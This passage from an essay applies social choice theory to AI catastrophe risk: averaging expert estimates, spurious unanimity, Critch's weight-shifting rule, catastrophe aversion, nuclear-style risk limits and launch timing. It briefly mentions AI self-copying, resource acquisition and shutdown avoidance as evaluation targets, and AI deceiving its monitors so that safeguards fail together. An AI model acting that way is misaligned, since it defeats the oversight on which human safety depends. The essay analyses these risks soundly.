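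The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the result depends heavily on the method of averaging. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the two groups' estimates in the small project, 20% and 0.12%, is about 10%. A geometric average, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them, gives 1.7%. Jones's planner with a risk aversion of 2 would accept a risk of up to 4.9% if AI brought only faster growth, and so would refuse AI under the ordinary average but accept it under the geometric one. The restricted principle requires the ordinary average.

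That average can waste information. Suppose that exactly one of three AI systems, A, B and C, has a dangerous flaw. One tester has found A safe, and another has found B safe, so each gives C a 50% chance of having the flaw. If a regulator can withdraw either C alone or both A and B, each tester thinks either choice has a 50% chance of removing the flaw, and the restricted principle makes society indifferent between them. But the two findings together imply that the flaw is in C. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) credits Mongin and Marcus Pivato with discovering this problem, which they call complementary ignorance, and notes that geometric averaging escapes it. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle could have pooled their information instead.

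People can agree on a probability and all be wrong. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Someone who draws a white ball gives only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is certainly even, but averaging their reports would still give 10%. The two people would correct their estimates if they heard each other's, so experts should share their evidence before anyone averages their numbers.

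### Ruling out bets

A less demanding repair, proposed in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013), keeps more of the original principle. It starts from the difference between trading and betting. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, both gain from a swap, and neither can be mistaken about their own taste. If Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, both will happily bet on it, but they can't both be right.

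Under the no-betting principle, everyone affected must prefer the new option, and there must be a single probability at which they would all still prefer it. Racing fails this test because each country would need its own chance of winning to be above 60%, and no single probability can give both countries that chance.

Many deals between people with different beliefs would still appeal to both sides if they shared the same belief. In one example, an inventor thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success, while an investor thinks it has a 30% chance. He puts up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. By his own estimate, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on any probability from 30% to 90%.

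A regulator can apply this test without knowing what people believe, which is useful if they might lie about it. The shared probability can fall outside the range of people's actual estimates, because all of those estimates may be wrong. This makes the test lenient. Everyone might put the risk of a plan at 5% or more, and the plan could still pass because they would also have wanted it at 1%.

The no-betting principle also leaves many questions open. It removes the argument for racing but doesn't support the treaty. The paper contrasts private trades with decisions that a country must make for everybody, such as whether to use nuclear power, and suggests averaging for those decisions. Choosing a level of AI risk is also a decision made for everybody.

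### Ranges of probabilities

Most people cannot honestly give the chance of an AI catastrophe as a single number. They may find it easier to give a range, and to prefer one policy to another only if the first is at least as good as the second at every probability in the range.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) accept that restricting the Pareto principle solves the problem when each person has a single probability for catastrophe. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) reports that Danan and colleagues later proved that the full principle can work under one condition when people have ranges of probabilities. If people's values are diverse enough, society can count everyone's welfare only if at least one probability lies in everyone's range. A sceptic whose range is 0.01% to 1% and a worried person whose range is 5% to 40% don't meet this condition,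 because their ranges don't overlap.

Kurata and Nakamura study how society should choose when people are unsure of the probabilities. They propose that if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, society shouldn't either. They prove that, again with diverse values, a society that follows this rule can count more than one person's welfare only if those people share a single exact probability, and not just the same range of probabilities.

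Suppose both countries now say that country 1's chance of winning is somewhere from 30% to 70%. Country 1 can't be sure that the treaty is at least as good as racing, because its chance of winning might be 70%. Country 2 can't be sure either, because country 1's chance might be 30%. The proposed principle would then stop society from judging the treaty at least as good, even though the treaty's total is higher than racing's at every probability. The countries' agreement that they can't be sure is spurious even though their beliefs are identical, because each relies on a different part of the same range.

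Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit their principle to choices where everyone ranks the possible outcomes in the same way. Society must then take every combination of people's probabilities into account, by including some weighted average of each combination in its own range. An earlier theorem by Danan and colleagues supplies an outer limit. For the sceptic and the worried person, the two results together mean that society's range must stay between 0.01% and 40% and must include at least one figure from 1% to 5%. A government that planned only for a 40% risk, or only for a 0.01% risk, would break the rule. One that used 2% would not. (Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove a similar result for people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own values.)

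This seems a reasonable way to treat both camps, but it permits very different policies. Society could use a single probability or nearly the whole range from 0.01% to 40%, and with a wide range it often could not tell which path is better.

### The case for respecting people's own judgment

All these repairs allow society to overrule a preference that everyone shares. Defenders of the full Pareto principle can object that nobody is in a position to do that. People choose careers, marriages and investments based on their own beliefs, and others usually respect those choices without checking the reasoning. A planner who rejects the two countries' estimates has to use another one, and nobody has shown that the planner's would be more accurate. Qu, who proposes another restriction on the principle, says this restriction can justify "benevolent paternalism".

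Mongin also discusses a democratic form of the objection. If political decisions are legitimate because they come from the people, then a decision that all citizens support should stand, whatever their reasons. Mongin replies that this argument is about what people decide, whereas the Pareto principle is about what they prefer. He thinks spurious unanimity also causes some trouble for democratic sovereignty, but not enough to call it into question.

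This distinction seems right. If citizens all vote for Fast but for incompatible reasons, officials may still have a duty to carry out the vote. But they shouldn't cite it as evidence that Fast is good for everyone, and it would be better if they first told voters that their expectations conflict. The argument from autonomy is also weaker for an AI race than for a duel, because duellists risk only their own lives, while two governments that agree to race also endanger their citizens and everyone in other countries.

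### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved a theorem about what follows if a society does keep the full principle. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people with different values and beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

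In his example, Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They don't care about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, and no robot that gives fixed weights to their welfare can offer it.

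Under the theorem, a Pareto-optimal machine must evaluate each person's welfare using that person's own beliefs. It must also multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to the machine's observations so far. Someone whose predictions come true gains influence, and the machine also does more to serve that person's interests.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist about AI start with equal weights. Each year, the optimist gives a 90% chance that no serious incident will happen, and the pessimist gives a 50% chance. If the first year passes without an incident, the ratio of the optimist's weight to the pessimist's becomes 0.9 to 0.5, or 64:36. If there is an incident, it becomes 0.1 to 0.5, or 17:83. The table shows how the weights change over time if both keep the same yearly estimates.

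| What happens | Optimist's weight | Pessimist's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One year without an incident | 64% | 36% |
| An incident in the first year | 17% | 83% |
| Five years without an incident | 95% | 5% |
| Five years without an incident, then one with | 79% | 21% |

The theorem doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Critch's machine has no single set of beliefs and values. It acts as if either the optimist is right about the world and only the optimist's welfare matters, or the pessimist is right and only the pessimist's welfare matters. It treats events as evidence about which is the case. Critch admits that this connection between facts and values is a fiction.

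Alice and Bob's bet also has the structure of spurious unanimity. At any probability they might agree on, the bet yields 30 in total, while sharing the cake yields 40. Anyone who rejects spurious unanimity therefore has little reason to accept that the weights must shift.

Bets can still be useful. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) hope that bets will make countries more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race for one. The two countries rejected a treaty worth 0.6 to each. Suppose a new treaty divides the same total of 1.2 unevenly, giving 0.9 to whichever country is ahead on an agreed test and 0.3 to the other. If each country is 70% sure of being ahead, it expects 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, more than the 0.7 it expects from racing. The new treaty also passes the no-betting test, because both countries would still prefer it to racing if they agreed that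 their chances were equal. The treaty would require a test of who is ahead that both countries trust, and benefits that they can divide.

### Would voters accept shifting weights?

Voters would probably struggle to accept the same rule within a society. After five years without a catastrophe, the pessimist's welfare would count for about a twentieth as much as the optimist's, although the pessimist would have just as much to lose in one. People who believe in political equality don't think a bad forecast should reduce anyone's claim to protection.

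The bet is also unfair to people who specifically fear extinction. Suppose the pessimist expects a 10% chance of extinction every year, without any warning, while the optimist expects none. Each safe year shifts weight to the optimist, and after ten years the ratio is 74:26 in the optimist's favor. If the pessimist is right, nobody will be alive to reward the correct prediction. Such pessimists would have a reason to agree to the bet only if they got something extra at the start, such as more influence over the early decisions.

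The losers would also have little reason to keep the bargain. Critch and Russell warn that such a contract works only if the parties still honour it after its bets are settled. People who had lost most of their influence over AI would surely try to renegotiate. Critch also assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs and has already taken them into account, and he leaves open how to stop people from misreporting them. A company that gained influence after each year without a reported incident would have a strong motive to hide incidents.

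A weaker version would be easier to defend: society could count everyone's welfare equally and use the shifting weights only to combine their predictions. In the example, the average chance of an incident would start at 30%, then fall to 24% after a year without an incident or rise to 43% after a year with one. The optimist and the pessimist might both prefer Critch's rule beforehand, but only because each expects to be proved right.

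### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Under Critch's formula, this result alone would shift the two groups' weights from equal to 79:21 in the experts' favour. But the result is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person can be right about that and wrong about whether AI will escape human control.

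New evidence can widen a disagreement. Suppose an optimist gives a 1% chance that advanced AI will prove uncontrollable and a pessimist gives a 30% chance. They agree that a serious warning incident in the next two years is 60% likely if AI is uncontrollable and 10% likely if it isn't. An incident would raise their estimates to 6% and 72%, which more than doubles the gap between them. Two years without an incident would lower the estimates to 0.4% and 16%. After eight years without one, they would be at 0.04% and 1.6%, provided that each two-year period was an independent test. Even people who interpret evidence in the same way may therefore need years of it before they agree.

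Observations on which the two sides make different predictions would help more. The 22 people in the small project looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or one percentage point out of 20. However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Their disagreement was therefore partly about when and how AI would do harm.

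Companies could remove another part of the disagreement by publishing their safety tests and near misses. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two rational people start with the same beliefs, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal, even if they have seen different evidence. If experts still disagreed after sharing everything they had seen, they must have started from different assumptions, for example about how readily a more intelligent system would turn against the people who built it.

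## Risks that everyone shares and probabilities nobody knows

Experts who agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe would still have to decide how bad it is for everyone to die at once. Suppose a society must accept either a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die or the certain death of 1% of them. Both options have 80 million expected deaths, and if a fair lottery picks the victims in the second, each person's risk is 1% either way. A planner who adds up expected welfare therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other.

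Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, which could make it far worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Even people who care only about those alive today may not consider the two equally bad, and they disagree about which is worse.

### Equal chances and large disasters

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose that either Ada or Ben must die, and that society considers the two deaths equally bad. Society could choose Ada to die, or it could toss a coin. If it ranks gambles by expected utility, as the theorem requires, it must be indifferent between these options, because the coin only mixes two equally bad outcomes. But the coin gives Ada and Ben each a chance to live, while choosing Ada gives her none. Diamond concluded that society should not have to rank gambles by expected utility.

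A defender of Harsanyi can reply that this preference is unstable. Once the coin has picked Ada, society again faces a choice between her certain death and a coin toss, so it seems to have a reason to toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ada has already had her fair chance. That seems right, but it means society must judge an outcome partly by how it came about.

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney connected equal chances with the size of disasters in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). He assumed that society cares only about the number of deaths. Let *u*(*n*) be the value of *n* deaths, and suppose society would rather have two people each face an independent 50% risk than have one of them die for certain. With independent risks, there is a 25% chance that nobody dies, a 50% chance that one person dies and a 25% chance that both do. The preference therefore means that

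¼ *u*(0) + ½ *u*(1) + ¼ *u*(2) > *u*(1)

which simplifies to

(*u*(0) + *u*(2)) / 2 > *u*(1)

A society that prefers equal risks must treat a second death as adding less harm than the first. If no deaths count as 0 and one death as −10, two deaths must count as better than −20. A society that is averse to large disasters considers two deaths in one accident worse than two separate deaths, so it can't also prefer equal risks.

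If each further death adds less harm than the one before, up to 8 billion deaths, society should prefer a 1% chance of extinction to the certain death of 80 million people. Few people who worry about AI would expect a concern for equality to support that conclusion.

The conflict depends on the risks being independent, as *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) points out. The table shows four ways to put Ada and Ben in danger. In each, the expected number of deaths is one.

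| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society chooses Ada | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each faces an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin decides whether both live or both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A society that wants to give people equal chances and avoid both people dying can toss a coin to pick one victim. Keeney's society would be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing Ada, because it considers only the number of deaths.

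Bernard and colleagues prove that if two people's individual risks stay the same, the distribution of deaths becomes more catastrophic exactly when the chance that both die rises. For larger groups, the most catastrophic arrangement concentrates deaths in the same events, while the least catastrophic keeps the number of deaths as constant as possible. If everyone's risk is 1%, the most catastrophic arrangement is a 1% chance that everyone dies, and the least catastrophic is the certain death of 1% of people. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone is therefore the most catastrophic way to impose a given risk on each person.

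Making risks more equal can make it either more or less likely that many people die together. Suppose that Ada has a 50% risk of death and Ben an independent 25% risk, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. If a new policy gives each of them a 37.5% risk, that chance could fall to zero or rise as high as 37.5%, depending on how their risks are correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which could make good and bad drivers more equally safe but also contain a fault that crashes every car on the same day. An AI system that everyone relied on could likewise make people's risks more equal while exposing them all to the same failure.

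It's unclear how averse people are to large disasters. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) tested Keeney's idea by comparing the certain death of one unidentified person with an independent risk of 1 in *N* for each of *N* people. In a large population, the independent risks leave a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. The results suggested that most people would rather avoid the chance of several deaths. But *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviewed studies of people's attitudes to such risks and found more evidence against aversion to catastrophes than for it.

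It is not obvious that society should be more averse to deaths in one disaster than to the same number of separate deaths. A planner who considers 1,000 deaths in one disaster worse than 1,100 separate deaths would let 100 more people die to avoid the disaster. If this aversion were extreme, society would have to give up any benefit, however large, for the slightest reduction in the risk of catastrophe. *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* shows that some results from social choice theory can lead to this position, because they can make society value a catastrophe as infinitely bad even though there is a limit to how bad it is for each person.

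### Outcomes or prospects?

Marc Fleurbaey instead judges a policy ex post, by how people's lives turn out. In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), he recommends a criterion called the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome. The planner then multiplies each level by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results.

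A planner who dislikes inequality could, for example, average the square roots of people's welfare and square the result. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, an outcome in which only one of Ada and Ben survives is worth

((√1 + √0) / 2)² = 0.25

to each of them, although their average welfare is 0.5. The coin that picks one victim therefore scores 0.25, independent risks score 0.375, and the coin that decides whether both live or both die scores 0.5. This planner would rather have Ada and Ben live or die together, because neither would then end up worse off than the other.

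The same planner would give the certain death of 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, a score of 0.99², or 0.980, and a 1% chance of extinction a score of 0.990. They would accept an extinction risk of almost 2% to prevent those deaths. A dislike of unequal outcomes therefore makes a risk of extinction more acceptable, just as Keeney's preference for equal chances did.

The case for judging outcomes is strongest when society knows that some people will lose but not who they are. Each person in the world might accept a 1% risk of death for some benefit. But a planner who knows that 80 million people will die already knows the final distribution of welfare, and those 80 million would object if they knew they were the victims.

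People who judge policies ex ante, by each person's prospects, can object that this planner sometimes forbids what everyone wants. Suppose Ada and Ben could each have a welfare of 1 for certain, or toss a coin that gives the winner 1.9 and the loser 0.2. Each expects 1.05 from the toss, so both prefer it. Under the square-root rule the toss scores only 0.83, so the planner forbids it. It's hard to say whom the toss would wrong, since both of them chose it with the same chance of winning.

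The ex post approach also has trouble with Diamond's example, because one person dies whether society chooses Ada or tosses a coin. An earlier paper, *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006), defends the approach against Diamond and examines how it could take fair chances into account. One possibility is to treat being denied a fair chance as a loss of welfare in itself.

The dispute matters less for extinction than for smaller disasters. If everyone shares the same fate in every outcome, Fleurbaey's criterion gives the same kind of answer as one based on prospects. Among the nine people, inequality arises only because success benefits some more than others. With the square roots, Fast scores 1.08, Slow 1.03 and Halt 1.00, so this planner still chooses Fast.

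### Should humanity fear extinction more than people fear death?

Growiec and Prettner offer a reason for society to be more cautious about extinction than individuals are about their own deaths. A family, a nation or a species can replace the people it loses unless all its members die at once.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, turn this into a model. In each period, a person dies with probability *m*, and humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. Purely selfish people multiply the value of consumption in the next period by

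(1 − *M*) × (1 − *m*)

A selfish person doesn't care whether others survive, so the risk of individual death (*m*) and the risk of extinction (*M*) reduce the value of the future in the same way. People who care about their descendants' welfare as much as their own also count births. If births exactly replace individual deaths, *m* drops out and only 1 − *M* remains. With both risks at 1%, selfish people discount the next period by about 2%, while people who care fully about their descendants discount it by 1% because of extinction risk.

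The model also has a version based on evolution. A child carries about half of each parent's genes, so one birth makes up for only part of one death. No birth can make up for extinction. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of dying young and each survivor leaves three children. If the deaths are independent, a large population grows by 50% per generation. If each generation instead survives or dies together, the population has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting ten generations.

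Growiec and Prettner infer in *The Economics of p(doom)* that individuals may be willing to accept a higher risk of their own death than the risk of extinction humanity should accept. The reasoning is sound for anyone who wants a family line or the species to continue, but births that restore the population don't bring back the people who died. A member of group C who dies in an AI catastrophe loses as much as if they had died alone. The argument depends on how much people care about their descendants, so the purely selfish people in the model have no reason to accept it. The evolutionary version of the argument might explain why people fear extinction, but it doesn't show that they should.

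The "paradox" in the title is that a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. A simple calculation supports this for a permanent hazard. If welfare is 1 in every period until extinction, its expected total at a hazard of *M* is 1/*M*, or 100 at 1% and 50 at 2%. Lowering the hazard from 1% to 0.9% adds 11.1 to the total, while lowering it from 2% to 1.9% adds only 2.6. The same reduction is worth less in the more dangerous world because the future it protects is shorter.

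The opposite is true for a danger that comes once and then passes. Removing a 10% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a 1% risk, because the future that follows is the same. The paradox therefore doesn't apply if humanity has to get through a single dangerous transition to advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner also make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the danger.

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would develop AI only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%, assuming a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year and AI that raises growth to 30% a year. Jones's planner, with a higher risk aversion of 2 and slower growth with AI of 10% a year, accepts a risk of up to 4.9%.

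The difference comes mainly from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. At that level, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six, based on what people pay to avoid danger. Putting six into Growiec and Prettner's formulas raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their low figure is therefore little evidence of whether extinction deserves special caution. A government that used it would also have to value ordinary safety about 70 times as highly as the American government does.

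### How other industries set limits

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to decide how much rarer a large accident should be than a small one. They often use a frequency–fatality curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. ARIA hopes that researchers can adapt these curves to AI.

The Netherlands has used guidelines for hazardous industrial sites that allow an accident killing at least ten people once in 100,000 years, and one killing at least 100 people once in 10 million years. A tenfold increase in deaths makes the allowed frequency 100 times lower, so the guidelines give large disasters more than proportional weight. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people was an intolerable risk if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

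Neither limit works for extinction, because no activity could meet it at that scale. If the allowed frequency falls only in proportion to the number of deaths, the British limit would allow an event that kills 8 billion people once in 800 billion years. The Dutch limit would allow one once in about 64 sextillion years. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that humanity would survive for a few hundred thousand years, or perhaps millions, if it faced only natural dangers. Regulators designed both limits for local accidents at single sites.

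The American approach to nuclear power is easier to apply because it starts from the danger to each person. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that a reactor should raise nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident by no more than 0.1%, and their risk of dying from cancer by no more than the same percentage. That allows an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year for accidental death and about 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer. Since few reactor accidents would kill anyone, engineers also use simpler targets, such as serious damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

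If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so the first goal would limit that chance to 1 in 2 million a year. At that rate, the total risk would take about 210,000 years to reach the 10% risk of Fast. The AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month for one company is over 200,000 times the limit.

Supporters of a strict limit can fairly ask why society should let AI companies endanger the public so much more than power companies may. One answer is that a country can get electricity in other ways, while the members of group A may have no substitute for the treatments that AI would bring. If AI halved the ordinary death rate of about 1% a year, even a catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would leave people alive today safer on balance. The nuclear goal would still rule out that risk, because it leaves out lives saved.

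The nuclear industry can also check its estimates against a long record. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed the cores of five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the American target, which suggests that serious accidents have been more common than regulators wanted.

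AI has no such record. Ten years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against hazards above about 26% a year, since a 26% hazard would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Humanity would need about 6 million safe years to show from experience alone that the hazard was below 1 in 2 million a year.

Engineers' estimates of accidents they have never seen are most reliable when parts fail independently. If a pump fails once in 1,000 years and its backup is out of order 1% of the time, both should be down together about once in 100,000 years. This assumes that nothing disables both at once. But safeguards on an AI system may all fail together if the system learns to deceive the people and programs that monitor it.

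Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung address this difficulty in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) by comparing thresholds for risk with thresholds for capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is more principled because it directly specifies how much danger is too much, but it is harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk.

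This is a sensible way to use numbers that nobody fully trusts, but it still requires them. A company that stops when its AI reaches a certain capability still has to judge how likely that capability is to cause a catastrophe. Society can state a limit openly, as the nuclear industry does, more easily than it can gather the kind of evidence that the industry uses to check its limit.

### Choosing without knowing the probability

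Suppose the nine people know only that Fast carries a risk between 1% and 30%, and Slow a risk between 0.5% and 6%. Both risks depend on how hard advanced AI is to control, so they are high or low together. The earlier figures of 10% and 2% are now only central estimates.

The nine have a total welfare of 9.48 if Slow succeeds and 10.86 if Fast succeeds. At a 30% risk, for example, the expected total under Fast is 0.70 × 10.86 = 7.60.

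| Total for all nine | Halt | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risks (Slow 0.5%, Fast 1%) | 9.00 | 9.43 | 10.75 |
| Central estimates (Slow 2%, Fast 10%) | 9.00 | 9.29 | 9.77 |
| High risks (Slow 6%, Fast 30%) | 9.00 | 8.91 | 7.60 |
| **Largest regret** | **1.75** | **1.32** | **1.40** |

A very cautious planner could choose the path with the highest worst-case total. That path is Halt, which guarantees 9.00, while Slow could fall to 8.91 and Fast to 7.60. The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule in the 1940s. It resembles the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, under which society should avoid a possible disaster even before it has proof of the danger.

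The main objection is that the rule's choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate, which usually has the least supporting evidence. If the highest possible risk of Slow were 5% instead of 6%, its lowest total would be 9.01, and the rule would select Slow. Lowering the optimistic estimates to zero would not change the choice. The result also assumes that Halt is safe. Growiec and Prettner note that AI might reduce other extinction risks, for example by designing vaccines, although it might also increase them by designing deadly pathogens. If halting AI left the nine with an extra 1% risk of extinction that Slow would have removed, Slow would have the better worst case.

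Leonard Savage proposed another rule in 1951, which is to minimise the largest possible regret. A path's regret is how much less it gives than the best path would have given in the same case. If the risks turn out to be low, Fast would have been best, so the regret is 10.75 − 9.00 = 1.75 for Halt and 1.32 for Slow. If they are high, Halt would have been best, so the regret is 1.40 for Fast and 0.09 for Slow. Slow has the smallest maximum regret, at 1.32. This rule suits people who fear both missing the benefits of AI and causing a catastrophe.

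However, options that nobody chooses can affect the result. Suppose a government rules out Halt. If the risks are high, the best remaining path is Slow, and the regret from Fast falls from 1.40 to 1.31. The largest regret from Slow is still 1.32, so the rule now selects Fast. Removing the safest path would move society from a middle course to the most dangerous one, though nobody had learned anything new about the risks. Whoever writes the list of options could exploit this, as they can under some voting rules.

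A planner who uses the central estimates chooses Fast, as before. The objection is that these estimates give a false impression of knowledge. If the planner instead considers only the low and high cases and thinks them equally likely, Fast wins by just 9.177 to 9.172. Slow becomes best when the chance of the high case rises above about 50%, and Halt becomes best above 83%. No evidence about AI is precise enough to distinguish a 49% chance of the high case from a 51% chance.

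A defender of expected welfare can reply that refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid this problem. A society that chooses Halt gives up the chance of large gains, which makes sense in terms of expected welfare only if it considers the high case very likely. Stating the probability at least lets others challenge it. This is a good argument for publishing the estimates and the range over which the choice would stay the same, but a weaker one for acting on a central estimate when small changes to it would reverse the decision.

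Uncertainty could also change the result of a vote. Suppose all nine voters judge each path by its worst case. Members of group A can then expect 1.05 from Fast, 1.00 from Halt and 0.99 from Slow. They still rank Fast first, but Slow now comes last because its small benefit doesn't make up for a 6% risk. Group B still prefers Slow and group C still prefers Halt. Halt now beats both Slow and Fast by six votes to three, whereas Slow won when everyone knew the risks.

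Suppose the low and high cases are equally likely. If the nine learned which case was true before choosing, they could choose Fast in the low case and Halt in the high case, for an average total welfare of 9.88. Without that knowledge, the best they can expect is 9.18. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.70, or nearly 8% of their total welfare without AI, for research that could settle the question without running the risk.

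## Whose welfare counts

So far, the nine people have made up the whole world. A real country that chooses a path of AI development also endangers foreigners, children who can't vote and people who are not yet born. People have standing in a decision if their welfare or preferences count in it. Giving standing to more people can change which path is best, even if nobody's interests or beliefs change.

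### Settling who counts before anyone votes

A voting rule can't settle who has standing. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that anyone who wants to follow society's values must first make three decisions:

- **Standing:** whose values count?
- **Measurement:** how does one find out what those values are?
- **Aggregation:** how does one combine them?

Baum writes about the values that developers build into AI systems, but a society must make the same decisions before it can choose a risk level. A group can vote on who may vote, but only after someone has decided who takes part in that vote. In the United States, for example, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

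Suppose four foreigners would share the danger of the nine people's choice but not its benefits, so they rank Halt first, Slow second and Fast last. Without them, Slow beats Halt by six votes to three. With them, Halt wins by seven to six. If the nine vote on whether to admit the foreigners, they refuse by six to three, because groups A and B prefer Slow. If the foreigners can also vote on this, the result is seven to six for admitting them. In this example, majority rule therefore supports whichever electorate is voting.

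A planner who adds up welfare faces the same problem. Each of these foreigners has an expected welfare of 1.00 under Halt, 0.98 under Slow and 0.90 under Fast. If the planner counts up to six of them, Fast has the highest total. With seven, Slow does, and with 15, Halt does. For every nine Americans there are more than 200 people in other countries, so an American government that counted everyone equally would need to know how much of AI's benefit would reach the rest of the world. Each foreigner would prefer Fast to Halt only if Fast's success were worth more than 1.11 to them.

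### Counting only people who are alive now

Most governments give little weight to foreigners and even less to people who don't exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) analyzes when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He includes people in every country but leaves out future generations. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective, because only effects on people who already exist count.

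Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He argues that everyone alive today will otherwise die, as about 170,000 people do every day, and that superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest test compares launching at once with never launching. Let *p* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. The launch raises people's life expectancy if

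(1 − *p*) × remaining years after success > remaining years without it

He assumes people would have 1,400 years left to live if the launch succeeds and 40 if there is no launch. The launch then raises life expectancy as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 40 years is the worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. Small errors in these inputs barely change the limit. It would be 98% with a death rate of 0.05% and 97% with a rate of 0.08%.

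The limit depends far more on the assumption that success would deliver such long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If a safe launch instead had a 1% chance of bringing the full 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect to live about 54 years after success, and the limit would be 25%.

Bostrom labels his table of such limits "Acceptable AI-risk" and doesn't call a 97% risk unacceptable. But he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The test also leaves out the option of launching later, when the technology may be safer.

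### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting a little longer makes a catastrophe less likely, but some people die before the launch and miss their chance of a long life. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The table, calculated from this formula, shows how long people should wait.

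| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Launch once risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

At a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest when research is moderately fast. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

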